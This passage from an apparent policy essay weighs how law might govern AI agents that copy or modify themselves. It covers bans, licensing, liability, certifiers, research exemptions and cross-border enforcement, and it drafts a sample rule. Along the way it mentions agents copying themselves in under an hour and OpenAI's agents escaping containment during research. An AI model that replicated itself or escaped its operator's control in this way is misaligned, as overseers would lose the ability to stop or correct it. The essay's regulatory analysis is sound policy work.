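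The other complaint concerns companies' promises to pause. Sanders's announcement quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 no longer makes that promise unconditionally, and the company might not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

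Both companies reason that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. Hendrycks makes the same argument about competition among agents. The companies may be describing their position fairly, but their reasoning means that a regulator cannot treat a company's threshold as a fixed limit.

The personal newsletter therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI rated a model released in November 2026 "High" for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, that rating calls mainly for stronger security around the model. It does not restrict which changes an agent may make to itself or how many helpers it may launch, and none of the three frameworks has ever restricted customers' agents in these ways.

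### Ban, licence, registration or liability

Anyone drafting a rule on copying has to decide how much the state should examine in advance. A ban makes sense for conduct that hardly anyone has a good reason for, such as letting an agent install itself on other people's computers without permission, but not for ordinary copying, because coding agents launch helper agents every day.

Licensing allows useful systems to be used after an inspection. According to Tom's Guide, the American superintelligence bill would require companies to get authorisation to develop the advanced systems it does not ban, and approval to deploy them. It would also let the new department order a dangerous system modified or disconnected from the internet. Approving a template licenses a design, which costs much less than licensing each copy. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before new models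 are released, so a federal licence for agents looks unlikely while Trump is in office.

Registration only requires operators to say what they are running. It costs little and helps investigators, but a registered agent may still be harmful. Liability lets the operator choose the precautions and makes it pay if they fail. This works tolerably when a copy drafts a few wrong payments, but poorly when a lineage of copies spreads. If a company with €10 million in assets could cause €1 billion in damage to others, it can lose only 1% of that amount, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer could price the risk.

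Different rules can apply to different agents. A reasonable law might ban copying beyond the operator's control, require approved templates for agents that can take irreversible actions, and rely on registration and liability for most other agents.

### Who certifies, and who is exempt

The certifier could be a government department, as in the superintelligence bill, or a private evaluator under government supervision. Anthropic's bill and a bipartisan proposal by six members of Congress favour private evaluators. Under the bipartisan proposal, the Department of Commerce would appoint and oversee the auditors, according to 24.kg. Anthropic's bill would allow companies to pay the evaluators that examine them, provided that the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence.

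That condition is hard to enforce, since an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. If the department assigned evaluators at random and paid them from a common fund, a developer could not reward a lenient one. The certifier also needs to act quickly. Palisade's agents copied themselves in under an hour, which is too little time for a court to usefully hear evidence. Withdrawal should therefore take effect at once and remain in effect during any appeal, as an order would under the AI Kill Switch Act.

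Research needs an exemption because somebody has to test whether agents can replicate. The EU's AI Act exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research, and the AI Kill Switch Act exempts academic use. Both exemptions depend on purpose, which the July attack shows is a poor test, because OpenAI's agents got out during the kind of research that safety depends on. The exemption should instead depend on containment. Researchers should have to check that the agent can reach no outside systems, and they should lose the exemption as soon as an agent gets out.

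Ordinary spawning needs its own exemption, narrow enough that an agent cannot use it to escape. A helper agent could qualify if it runs on the operator's systems, has no permissions its parent lacks, and ends when its parent's job ends. It would still count towards the operator's total, so exempt helpers could not multiply without limit.

### Copies that cross borders

A national rule can govern what agents do in a country even if they were made elsewhere. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that sell models in the Union, and to foreign systems whose output people use there. This partly answers the British government's objection. Although Britain cannot prevent a copy from running abroad, it can require British banks to refuse any copy that lacks a valid approval.

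Countries would also have to decide whether to accept one another's certificates. If each country requires its own tests, a company operating in 20 countries needs 20 approvals for one template, but if every country accepts all foreign certificates, developers will go to the least demanding certifier. A country could accept foreign certificates only from certifiers whose tests meet a common minimum and who report withdrawn certificates immediately. The common minimum matters less than it may seem, since tests miss rare flaws anyway, but reporting a withdrawal a week late could cause serious harm.

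In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious approach, a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities. The American superintelligence bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements, with export controls among its tools. Such a treaty might prevent more capable models from being built, but it would not by itself stop the copying of existing models, including published ones that can already replicate.

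### A two-sentence rule and three cases

The following rule is an illustration and comes from no law or bill:

> An operator may let an AI agent start another agent, or change its own weights, harness, instructions, tools or permissions, only if the result matches a template that a recognised certifier has approved and not withdrawn. The operator must remain able to stop every agent descended from the first, and is liable for the harm those agents do, wherever they run.

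Suppose a coding agent launches a helper to search some files. If the template lists that helper, the launch is legal and needs no further approval. But users of coding agents can write their own helper definitions, and under this wording they would have to submit each new one to a certifier, even one that only told the helper to answer in French. Few people would comply, so the rule needs the exemption for ordinary spawning, with its limit on numbers.

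Suppose an accountant downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on tax documents and runs it as an agent for her clients. The fine-tuning is legal because the rule covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. (Under the superintelligence bill, the fine-tuning would be illegal during the pause if the original model had taken 10^25 calculations to train.) If her agent then asks for a second instance, no approved template matches its weights, so she must have them tested or do without the second instance. She might try to avoid this requirement with a script that starts a copy whenever the agent writes "I need help". The rule should treat that as the agent starting the copy, or anyone could evade the rule with a few lines of code.

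The rule puts no duty on the company that published the original model. S. 2938 would, because it counts open publication as deployment. Under EU guidelines, a person who changes a model takes on its developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. An accountant's fine-tuning would use far less. A limit based on computation works poorly for copying, because a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals without making it any harder to run. It is fairer to hold the accountant responsible for what her agent does and the publisher responsible for testing replication before release.

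If a German company's invoice agent starts a copy on a server in a country that doesn't restrict copying, the company remains responsible. If it cannot stop the copy, it has broken the law, even if the copy has done no harm. Enforcing the rule is harder against a foreign company that makes the same copy and offers it to German customers. The rule would have to define "operator" to include anyone whose agent acts for people in Germany, and even then a court might have no one to fine or property to seize.

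If the copy has no identifiable operator, liability can't stop it. Only the businesses it depends on can, and they would have to act before any court could. A drafter should add a third sentence protecting cloud companies, model providers and banks from lawsuits when they cut off an agent in good faith because its approval is missing or withdrawn. The sentence should also give the agent's owner a quick way to challenge the decision, since most of the agents cut off will probably be legitimate.
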